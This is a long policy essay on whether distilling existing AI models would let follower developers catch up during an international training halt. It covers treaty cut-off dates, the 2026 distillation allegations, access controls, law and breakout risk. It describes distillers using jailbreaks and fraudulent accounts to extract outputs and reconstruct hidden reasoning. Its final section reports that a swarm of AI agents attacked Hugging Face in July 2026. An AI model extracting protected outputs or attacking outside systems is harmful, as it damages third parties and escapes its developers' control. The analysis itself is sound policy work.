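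Whether Astra passes Barnett's test depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Barnett doesn't say how much harm counts as catastrophic, and concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Most models would probably stay in service if inspectors had to prove them dangerous, but Astra would probably fail on its hacking ability alone if its owner had to prove it safe. Barnett recommends caution because governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, which suggests that the owner should bear the burden.

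The simple exemption in MIRI's draft may therefore be out of date for the best models. A halt that began in late 2026 might have to control how people use them. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Monitors could look for forbidden workloads, such as weapons design, or verify that chips run only approved models. Both would require supervising even small clusters if they could run a dangerous model, and Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult.

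A list of approved models would also determine which models followers could legally distill from. If it left out the closed frontier models and kept the open-weight ones, followers would gain little from distillation, because the leading followers built most of those open models themselves. They could still train on answers they had saved and improve their own models within the cap, but their best remaining teachers would be four to eight months behind the old frontier, by most of the estimates given earlier. The catch-up argument is strongest when the top models remain on sale, but the danger test gives governments a reason to take those models off the market.

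### The rush before the cut-off date

An exemption for old models needs a cutoff date, and developers who know the date in advance have a reason to hurry. In the year or two before a treaty like MIRI's took effect, a developer could train a model with as many FLOP as it could afford, then keep that model in service afterwards. The sensible commercial response would be to start the largest run it could finish in time.

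Barnett describes the same incentive for hardware. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips so that they have unmonitored computing power when it arrives. Followers could also stockpile teacher output. Buying a few hundred billion tokens of answers in the last months before a halt would cost little compared with a frontier training run, and the draft doesn't limit how much text anyone may store.

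Developers would rush to meet whatever condition the cutoff date applies to. MIRI's draft exempts models created by the date, so a company would have to finish training in time but wouldn't need to release anything. A model that had never left its servers would be exempt, just like ChatGPT. If the exemption covered only models already on the market, companies would rush to release them, probably with less safety testing, and followers would get new models to distill from at the last moment.

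An exemption for every model created before the halt would let companies distill from models they have not released. Edwards and Emberson note that leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models. During a halt, such a company could have a large unreleased model write solutions, keep the best ones, and use them to fine-tune a cheaper public model within the 10^23 FLOP limit. Its products would keep improving until they caught up with the hidden model, even though nobody was training a new frontier model. The gap between the leader and its followers at the start of the halt would also be wider than public test scores suggested.

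Negotiators could reduce the rush by setting the cutoff date in the past, for example on the day talks began. A model finished after that date would get no exemption, so nobody could sell access to it. This would remove most of the commercial reward for rushing, but the owner could still claim to have deleted the model and keep using it privately, and nobody could check.

A register would help with a different problem, that of developers who train a model after the cut-off date and claim it is older. On that date, each owner could file a cryptographic hash of every model it wanted to exempt. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice no other file produces the same one. Inspectors could later check that a model running in a data centre matched a code on the list, without holding the weights. The draft has no such register, but one of the preliminary stages its framers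 sketch would have the United States and China notify each other of major training runs in advance, which would at least reveal a rush while it was happening.

### How earlier rules treated what already existed

The European Union's exemption is mostly a grace period. New general-purpose models had to meet transparency and copyright duties from 2 August 2025, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) reported. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 111*, providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), but did not change that date. During those two years, companies may sell the old models and train them further. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that a modified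 version gets the same extra time if both it and the original were on the market before 2 August 2025.

The EU's rule for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, comes closer to MIRI's approach. Systems already in use are generally exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. MIRI's draft also lets people keep an old model as it is, but it sets a numerical limit on changes, which is easier to enforce than a judgement about what is significant.

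A cut-off date can also move later, as happened with the high-risk rule. The exemption originally covered systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The amended EU AI Act changes the cut-off to the day the high-risk rules start to apply, which legislators had postponed. Developers therefore gained extra time to release exempt systems.

Governments have agreed before to give up weapons they already had. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and other capital ships. The treaty named the ships to be scrapped, and the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens. This worked because a battleship is enormous, takes years to build and can't be copied, so a government could watch a rival's ship being broken up and know that it was gone.

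The Washington negotiations also produced a dispute over the cut-off. Japan commissioned the battleship Mutsu in October 1921, a few weeks before the conference opened, and the American plan listed it for scrapping as unfinished. Japan insisted the ship was complete and kept it. In return, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, so the dispute added four other ships to the world's fleets.

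The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 1970, accepted existing arsenals. It recognised as nuclear-weapon states those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Governments began signing it in July 1968, after the cutoff, so no other state could qualify by rushing to test a device. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing it and North Korea did so after leaving.

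MIRI's draft resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in letting the holders of a dangerous technology keep it, but it attaches the privilege to models instead of countries. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model would benefit. Only a handful of companies own the closed frontier models, so for those models the privilege would be nearly as exclusive as the nuclear one. The nuclear treaty set no numerical limit on how far the five nuclear states could improve their weapons and only committed them to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. Under MIRI's draft, the owner of an existing model would face a fixed limit on each further training run.

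## Limiting access to the models that could serve as teachers

If a halt leaves the strongest closed models in service, a follower that wants to distill them has to collect their answers. The owners decide who can buy answers, how many each buyer can get and how much of the model's reasoning buyers see. American AI companies tightened these controls in 2026 after finding thousands of false accounts that they believe Chinese competitors were using to collect training data.

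### The 2026 allegations

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it says the three developers got access through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence Anthropic described |
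|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, censorship-safe answers on sensitive politics | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata leading to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product roadmap |

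MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the newer model was worth an immediate switch, though Lambert doubts that stronger teachers always teach better.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic claims high confidence in each attribution and says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. But its post included no logs or account records, and its one sample prompt only approximates the real ones. Nobody outside the accused companies knows how many of the exchanges were used as training data. The counts may also include some ordinary use, since Anthropic describes one reseller that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests across more than 20,000 accounts.

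Moonshot has denied part of the charge, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that its Kimi K3 model had improved through original changes to its architecture and not distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This denial leaves open whether Moonshot collected Claude's answers.

OpenAI made a similar complaint eleven days before Anthropic's post, in a letter to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. Defense One (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim to have seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also wrote that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces to longer processes that generated synthetic data,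 cleaned it and trained models on preferences between answers.

In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to hold more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. That total may include the earlier campaigns.

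That month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six developers, adding StepFun to the five that Anthropic had already accused, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also called distillation the core of the developers' strategy, a much stronger claim than Lambert's estimates support. They say in the summary that distillation shortens development and lowers costs, but not by how much.

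Some details in the advisory are odd. The agencies list GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, months before either existed. They may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek released later. They also list gpt-oss-20b for Moonshot, but that is an open-weight model, so nobody needed access to OpenAI's servers to learn from it.

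China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. There is some truth in the claim about American companies. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese ones. But the Chinese models were open-weight, and their developers had published them for others to use.

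### Checking who the customer is

People who fail an identity check or are in a banned region cannot use any of the service. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers used these routes most, so students, independent researchers and new companies face the extra paperwork. A seller that bans a region also loses all its honest customers there.

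The main weakness is that American developers aren't the only ones selling access to their models. Cloud platforms and aggregators sell it too, and a grey market of proxies, which the agencies call "transfer stations", hides where requests come from. A developer's checks do little if a reseller doesn't also check its customers. Followers can also buy text that somebody else obtained honestly. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports a trade in conversation logs from legitimate accounts. Identity checks wouldn't catch this, because the people who asked the questions were genuine customers.

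### Watching how customers use the model

Volume limits cap how many answers one account can buy, so they do little against a follower with thousands of accounts. The traffic Anthropic linked to Alibaba came to about 640,000 conversations a day, but only about 26 per account, which is as many as a busy programmer might have.

Sellers therefore look for links between accounts. Anthropic uses classifiers to spot tens of thousands of slightly varied prompts aimed at the same narrow skill. The agencies' warning signs, listed in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), include round-the-clock use without human pauses and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to make campaigns spread across several sellers easier to detect.

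Detection doesn't restrict honest customers as long as it is accurate. But a company that runs automated jobs overnight can look like a distiller, and the seller has to examine more of its traffic to tell the difference. Anthropic hasn't said how many campaigns its classifiers miss or how many honest customers they flag. It does say that distillers replace banned accounts with new ones, and the agencies describe distillers whose systems automatically switch to another route when a seller blocks them. Detection probably makes distillation slower and more expensive without ending it.

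### Hiding the reasoning

Developers of reasoning models usually hide the full reasoning trace, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Customers get the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning. As a result, they cannot check the full reasoning for mistakes, and researchers have less material for studying how models think.

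How much withholding full traces hinders a follower seems to depend on the task. In the *Distillation Game* experiment, full traces accounted for nearly all of a very small student model's progress on school mathematics but added little on harder problems, and summaries gave part of the benefit. The results might be quite different for a student near the frontier.

Followers have tried to recover the hidden reasoning. Anthropic saw DeepSeek and Moonshot use Claude to reconstruct reasoning, and OpenAI says it disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI had linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. A reconstruction may differ from the model's original reasoning but can still be useful training text.

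### Altering the answers

A seller can also keep serving a suspected distiller but make the answers less useful. The agencies recommend varying responses, shortening the reasoning, making the style inconsistent, or switching customers to a weaker model without telling them. In February, Anthropic was still developing its own such measures and hoped they would not make Claude worse for legitimate customers.

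Earlier results suggest that mild alterations won't spoil the data. Muennighoff and colleagues' student improved a great deal even though almost half of its training traces ended in a wrong answer. Deliberate errors might do more damage than those accidental ones, but in mathematics and programming a follower can run a checker and discard whatever fails. Passing a distiller to a weaker model may not hinder it much either, if Lambert is right that smaller models often teach well. Alterations should work better on writing or research advice, where no program can check the answers.

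The agencies also found that some distillers have systems for judging the quality of the answers they receive, so they may notice bad ones. An honest customer whom the seller mistakes for a distiller has no such system and may rely on a bad answer without knowing why it is bad.

### Selling to a few customers, or to none

A developer can release a model only to customers it has chosen. Everyone else then loses access to the model's answers as well as its reasoning, and the developer can write audits into a few contracts more easily than it can police millions of accounts. A customer's employee or supplier could still pass answers on, but moving millions of them unnoticed would be hard. The restriction probably also shuts out most universities, small companies and poorer countries, and the developer gives up much of its revenue.

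If a company keeps a model off the market altogether, others can distill it only from answers that people have already saved. In ordinary competition, few companies would do this for long while a rival sold something similar.

### Whether the defences have slowed anyone

Reuters reported in November 2026 that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot and helped delay GLM-5.5, Z.ai's next flagship model. The story, carried in The Business Times, cites unnamed people familiar with the companies. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling from models made by Google and Meta.

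The evidence is thin, because the sources are anonymous and the companies also faced another obstacle. From 19 November, an American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of large overseas data centres (above roughly 750 H100s), and the same sources expected it to cause further delays. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, that week.

Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation take effect sooner than limits on computing power because they affect post-training, which developers use for the smaller releases between flagships. Limits on computing power affect the large pre-training runs. A halt would stop those runs for everyone, so a follower's remaining progress would come from the kind of work that access controls affect. Controls that make only a modest difference today might matter more during a halt.

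Moonshot's switch to other sellers points to a weakness in access limits that no single company can fix. A follower needs only one good teacher model, so protection depends largely on the least careful seller.

### What the law covers

Most AI companies' terms of service forbid customers to use model outputs to build competing models. Lambert says the companies have seldom enforced this. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. The terms also bind only those who accept them, and suing a company in China for breaking them would probably achieve little.

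Other kinds of law are poorly suited to distillation, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI. Copyright can protect a model's software code, but distillation copies only the model's text, which American copyright doesn't protect because it has no human author. Merely collecting a model's answers doesn't copy a patented method, and the companies haven't claimed that it does.

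Trade secret law comes closer to covering distillation. It protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. The companies' best argument is that thousands of coordinated accounts can learn things no normal customer could. An American appeals court allowed a similar claim over the mass copying of life insurance quotes, but that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code.

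Sokhansanj thinks the case would be different if distillers obtained complete hidden reasoning or token probabilities, but saw no evidence of this in July. OpenAI later reported an attempt to obtain its protected reasoning, which is closer to that exception, though OpenAI disrupted the attempt and it may have yielded little. Hiding reasoning traces may therefore also help a company legally, because it can at least argue that they are secret.

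The most promising route is probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the act. But someone who uses a false identity to get back in after the seller has cut off access may well violate it. This route fits the companies' complaint, which is mostly about fraud. But the companies would have to detect and block the distiller first, and prosecutors would still have to pursue defendants abroad.

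### What governments have done

The White House took its first major step on distillation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memorandum found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns with proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). Kratsios conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times quoted him.

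The memo promised that the government would share information with the companies, help them coordinate and explore ways to punish offenders. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called these commitments underwhelming. The promise to help companies coordinate does at least address the weakest-seller problem, since competing companies may fear antitrust law if they coordinate on whom to refuse.

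Congress has considered stronger measures. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would order assessments of these campaigns, publicly list those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April without opposition. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the draft covers entities in China and Russia.

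The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) cites experts who objected that the bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can rewrite at any time. They also objected that adding a name to the public list would require little evidence, and that the evidence might come from AI companies' reports about their competitors. They wanted the bill to target deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to require a published summary of the evidence for each name.

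Congress had probably not passed the bill by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging lawmakers to do so. A separate bipartisan bill, introduced in October, would have a federal standards agency write guidance on defending against distillation (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

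A US interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). China has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a reason to contain China's AI industry. Governments negotiating a halt would have even more reason to avoid a dispute like this.

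### The objection from open research

Lambert argues in Interconnects that governments risk wrongly targeting distillation itself. Distillation is a standard technique, and most start-ups and research groups with limited money have probably used it on Claude, GPT or Gemini. His own team's Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models. He thinks it is important to stop what the Chinese developers did, but would call it jailbreaking or abuse rather than distillation.

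He worries most about a rule that makes it legally risky to use Chinese open-weight models because their makers distilled American ones. Western academics and small companies depend on those models, and he thinks replacing them would take at least six months. The Chinese developers would probably carry on distilling.

The developers reply that they don't object to all distillation. Anthropic calls it legitimate and widely used. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, OpenAI wrote in its February letter that distillation has legitimate uses but that the company doesn't let customers build "imitation frontier AI models". This distinction would protect a student who fine-tunes a small model, but it leaves the company to decide what counts as an imitation. It also doesn't address Lambert's worry about Chinese open-weight models, which depends on what legislators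 do. The objection to a crackdown is mainly to how it defines the offence, and a definition based on fraud would resolve much of it.

Lambert also passes on an argument by Kevin Xu of the investment firm Interconnected Capital that cutting Chinese developers off from distillation could make them stronger competitors in the long run, because they may never learn how to lead if they rely on it. This is less of a worry under a compute cap, because developers who learned to lead couldn't legally do the large training runs that leading requires.

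### What changes under a halt

Today, data from a teacher loses value within months because a better teacher comes out. In a halt it keeps its value, so the follower can take years to collect it. The table below shows how long it would take to collect several datasets at 640,000 exchanges a day, the rate Anthropic linked to Alibaba, and at slower rates that better controls might enforce. It assumes one exchange per example.

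| Dataset | Exchanges | At 640,000 a day | At a tenth of that | At a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions Muennighoff and colleagues sent to Gemini | 59,029 | 2 hours | 22 hours | 9 days |
| Examples behind DeepSeek's distilled R1 models | 800,000 | 30 hours | 13 days | 4 months |
| Anthropic's February total | 16 million | 25 days | 8 months | 7 years |
| Anthropic's September total | 200 million | 10 months | 9 years | 86 years |

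Controls that cut the flow of exchanges with teacher models a hundredfold would stop a follower from building a very large dataset during most plausible halts, but would hardly delay one that wanted a narrow skill. A follower bound by the cap is also limited in how much data it can use. Within the MIRI draft's post-training limit, a student with 40 billion active parameters could train on about 400 billion tokens, or 200 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each.

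The notes to MIRI's draft treaty suggest that members could bar non-members from their APIs. This would give countries a reason to join, and it would target the developers who most need restraining, those in countries not bound by the treaty's compute cap. Every company in the coalition would have to apply the same ban, so non-members couldn't turn to whichever member company had the loosest rules. Resellers could still undermine the ban, and it wouldn't cover open-weight models.

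A ban on access by non-members would not stop followers inside the treaty. The draft treaty requires both the United States and China to join, so the best-placed followers would be members. Chinese negotiators might demand access to American models as a condition of signing. The treaty would then have to settle whether members may distill from one another's models. If it forbids this, inspectors could perhaps check the training data of large runs for a rival's outputs, but small runs would escape the check.

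Hiding reasoning traces is probably the control most likely to last for years. It takes little effort to maintain and works even if the seller doesn't know who the customer is. It also limits what followers can learn from second-hand logs, which lack the hidden text too. Identity checks could last if all the sellers kept them up. Detection and altered answers need constant work, because followers can keep testing a model that no longer changes much, and each mistake by the seller harms an honest customer.

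Restricting the strongest models to a few chosen customers would protect them better than any of these measures. There is no technical reason the restriction couldn't last for decades, but political pressure might end it sooner. Scher and colleagues expect countries to accept a halt partly because they can keep their existing AI services. A government whose companies and universities had lost the best of those services would have less reason to stay in the halt.

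## Whether catch-up makes a halt unstable

A halt is unstable if the governments inside it have growing reasons to cheat or leave, or if the governments it needs refuse to join. Catch-up could make a halt unstable by taking away the leading country's advantage, bringing more parties close enough to the frontier to attempt a breakout, or spreading dangerous abilities to less careful developers. How serious this is depends on how dangerous the existing models are, how long the halt lasts and which countries it binds.

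### The leader gives up its lead

American companies normally keep a lead of several months by releasing a better model while others copy the last one. A halt stops the new releases but others can still copy existing models, so the lead shrinks. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own draft treaty. A government that values the lead may refuse to sign, or may sign and later want to quit. The temptation to quit is probably greatest early on, while there is still a lead to preserve.

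President Trump opposed calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks his instinct is right. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that American military, economic and scientific leadership may depend on winning at the AI frontier.

A lead gives a country better tools now and a better chance of being the first to build the next, much stronger system. A halt forbids building that system. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no reason to build it first, and one that sees no such danger would not sign a halt. Catch-up should therefore matter most to governments in between, which fear the next generation of models but are more afraid of a rival having it.

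The value of having better tools now is also uncertain. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination, and why people treat it as decisive when manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also count.

The leader would keep its advantage in chips. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, an analysis that Anthropic cited put the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's main chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures overstate the gap between the two countries, because Chinese companies also use smuggled Nvidia chips and rent data centres abroad. Still, Chhabra thinks compute is the only area in which China meaningfully lags. Under a cap,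 the leader could not use its extra chips for large training runs, but it could still run more copies of an equally good model.

That advantage would easily outlast a halt of two or three years. It might not outlast the decades-long halt that MIRI's team has in mind, because chips wear out and China is trying to build every part of the supply chain itself. The leader's staff would also lose some of their edge if nobody had trained a frontier model for ten years.

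### More parties within reach of a breakout

Suppose each party near the frontier has a 3% chance of breaking out in any year, and each decides independently. With n such parties, the chance that at least one breaks out in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ

The percentages below are invented, but they show how the risk adds up.

| Parties near the frontier | Yearly chance for each | At least one breakout in a year | At least one in ten years |
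|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 6% | 46% |
| 6 | 3% | 17% | 84% |
| 6 | 1% | 6% | 45% |

If each party has a 3% chance of breaking the halt in a given year, going from two parties to six nearly triples the risk that at least one does. Inspections and the threat of punishment could cancel that increase by cutting each party's chance to 1%.

The formula leaves out how one breakout affects the other parties. In a LessWrong post about countries that stay outside a treaty, MIRI warns that governments may try to sabotage a secret project they discover. If they have their own chips and doubt that anyone can stop the project, they may abandon the treaty and race too. With six parties near the frontier, more could join that race.

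But a breakout takes chips as well as a good model, and the time it takes depends on how many chips the party has. The table below uses Scher and colleagues' assumed speed of about 10^15 operations a second for each H100. The first case is a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's. In the second, the party has already caught up by distillation and needs only a tenth as much compute to reach the same result. Both amounts are illustrative, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous new model would take.

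| H100s available | Starting from scratch | Starting from a caught-up model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 58 days | 6 days |
| 10,000 | 19 months | 58 days |
| 1,000 | 16 years | 19 months |
| 16 | 990 years | 99 years |

Catch-up makes the biggest difference to a party with 1,000 to 10,000 hidden chips, because it makes a hopeless or very slow project feasible. It doesn't help a party with sixteen chips. A government that can seize a data centre of 100,000 chips on its own territory could break out within two months even without catching up first, but catching up would cut that to six days and leave other governments much less time to react.

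Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that breakout would be too quick if the chips still exist. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen it to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use. The draft relies instead on inspection and on governments' willingness to enforce it. Barnett says a halt could fail if governments lack that willingness, though he expects that leaders who are worried enough to restrain their own companies would also act against others.

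A state that leaves MIRI's treaty would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and could still face sanctions or sabotage if it then raced for superintelligence. A government planning a breakout would presumably ignore this rule, but its refusal would warn the others. The stability of a halt depends on how many parties have both a strong model and thousands of chips that inspectors can't reach or that a government could seize. Distillation helps them get the model but not the chips.

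### Dangerous abilities in less careful hands

A follower could also do harm without breaking out. Its model might match the old frontier models at hacking but lack much of the safety training of the model it was distilled from, and the follower might publish the weights.

One reply is that followers would stop near a level that governments had already judged tolerable when they left the old models in service. The strength of this reply depends on why they judged it tolerable. If the models were too weak for anyone to cause a catastrophe with them, more owners would add little danger. If governments accepted them because a few companies ran them behind filters and could ban abusive customers, an open-weight copy would be a new risk. Barnett's danger test covers what somebody could do with a modified model, so models that pass it should be safe enough to copy. Many models from 2025 might pass,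 but GPT-6 Astra probably wouldn't because of its hacking ability.

Followers would also reach the old frontier without a halt, probably within a year, and then go further. A halt therefore doesn't cause this spread, but it changes what defenders can do about it. They lose the newer models they might have used to find flaws in their software before attackers did, but they get time to fix those flaws while attackers' models improve more slowly. Scher and colleagues think people might eventually protect all critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, though attackers could have the advantage for a while first. They are less hopeful about biological weapons, where attack may stay much cheaper than defence. A long halt should therefore make the spread of hacking skill less dangerous over time, but may do little about the spread of biological skill.

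### Whether laggards have more reason to join

A halt that kept every developer at its current level would be a poor offer to China. Chinese state media are already suspicious of American calls for restraint. When Amodei proposed slowing AI development in September 2026, China Daily wrote that one of the aims was "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. A treaty that let followers catch up with existing models would address part of that complaint.

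MIRI's proposal would give countries other reasons to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and richer members would help pay the costs of poorer ones. Countries that stayed out could lose access to chips and to members' markets for their AI services. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the incentives in earlier treaty proposals and found shared benefits and trade the most promising.

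The chance to catch up is a weak reason to stay in a halt, however, because a follower that has matched the old frontier already has most of that benefit and may then consider what it could gain by leaving. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Supervised access to chips should give members a stronger reason to stay, because the coalition can withdraw that access.

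Catch-up makes China more willing to join a halt and the United States less willing, which is the main difficulty for negotiators. They might agree to allow slower, more controlled catch-up, in which members may distill from approved models if they accept inspections. The bargain is easier for a short halt, since the leader gives up little in one year. Over ten years it would probably give up its whole lead in models.

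### One country, two countries or nearly all

Who the halt binds changes the effect of catch-up more than anything else.

| Who halts | Who can draw level | What could stop them from going further | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Chinese companies, after about six months | Their own shortage of chips | They can legally pass the old frontier |
| United States and China, with no controls on others | The next closest country, in perhaps two years | Its own shortage of chips | It can legally pass the old frontier |
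| United States, China and chip-making allies, with controls on others | Outsiders with access to good teacher models | The coalition's control of chips | Smuggling, or members unwilling to enforce the rules |
| Nearly every country | Most followers, by distillation | The cap and inspections | Secret projects by members |

Scher and colleagues based the six months in the first row and the couple of years in the second on benchmark scores from 2025. Most later estimates of China's lag are between four and eight months, so the first figure still looks reasonable.

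A country that slows down alone can delay progress only by about the length of its lead, if its rival keeps its current pace. By Epoch AI's figures, China is 8 points behind the United States and gains 15 points a year, so it would catch up with a halted United States in 6.4 months. If the United States instead slowed to 10 points a year, catching up would take 19 months. The frontier would then be 8 points lower than without the slowdown, which is 6.4 months of progress.

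But Chinese developers might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. Besides distilling, they copy methods that American companies have already proven and buy similar training data more cheaply. The analysis concludes that limits on American companies' compute or research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer delays before release might not shrink it at all.

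If that is right, the United States could regulate on its own with less risk than most people assume. But the analysis looks at slowdowns, and a halted leader cannot defend its lead. The essay *America First* also suggests that coordination among American companies might be enough, but admits this is speculation. It calls for a measure, which does not yet exist, of how much each foreign release depends on American models.

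Even a complete American halt would probably delay AI by more than six months, because China would have to advance without a leader to follow and with fewer chips. If China caught up after 6.4 months and then gained 7 points a year, the frontier would be about 10 points higher two years after the halt began. American companies would otherwise have reached that level in about eight months, so the halt would have delayed AI by about 16 months and left the United States about 10 points behind.

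A joint halt by the United States and China removes both leaders. MIRI argues that such a coalition could then maintain the halt without other countries, provided it included those with large stocks of chips and its members' close allies. American companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Countries outside the coalition could not replace their ageing chips, and the coalition would check that outsiders weren't training models remotely in its data centres. If a project kept going, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware.

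This is a good answer to the worry that outsiders would pass the old frontier, but a weaker one to the worry that they would reach it, because reaching it takes far fewer chips. It also assumes that nobody finds a way to train models with much less compute. MIRI thinks a country short of chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage, but warns that the country could speed this up by recruiting a few experienced researchers. Barnett adds that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing fast, so the coalition's task gets harder the longer it waits.

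Wider membership closes those gaps but leaves the risk of a secret project inside a member country. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to choose between the danger of such a project and the danger of ending the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Barnett also warns that coordination gets harder as AI development spreads, because more governments have to agree. Catch-up would spread development during the halt.

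### A treaty that pauses only dangerous models

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would have to include the United States and China. It would pause a model above its compute threshold only if auditors found the risk unacceptable. The leader would lose less than under an unconditional halt, because it could keep moving ahead until an audit stopped it. In principle, the same audit would stop a follower at the same level of danger. The threshold is the weak point, because a follower could distill a dangerous skill into a model below it and never face an audit. Each government would also have to enforce the pause on its own companies, even when a rival was about to catch up, and a risk test open to argument would make it easy to let them continue.

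### The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI later paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

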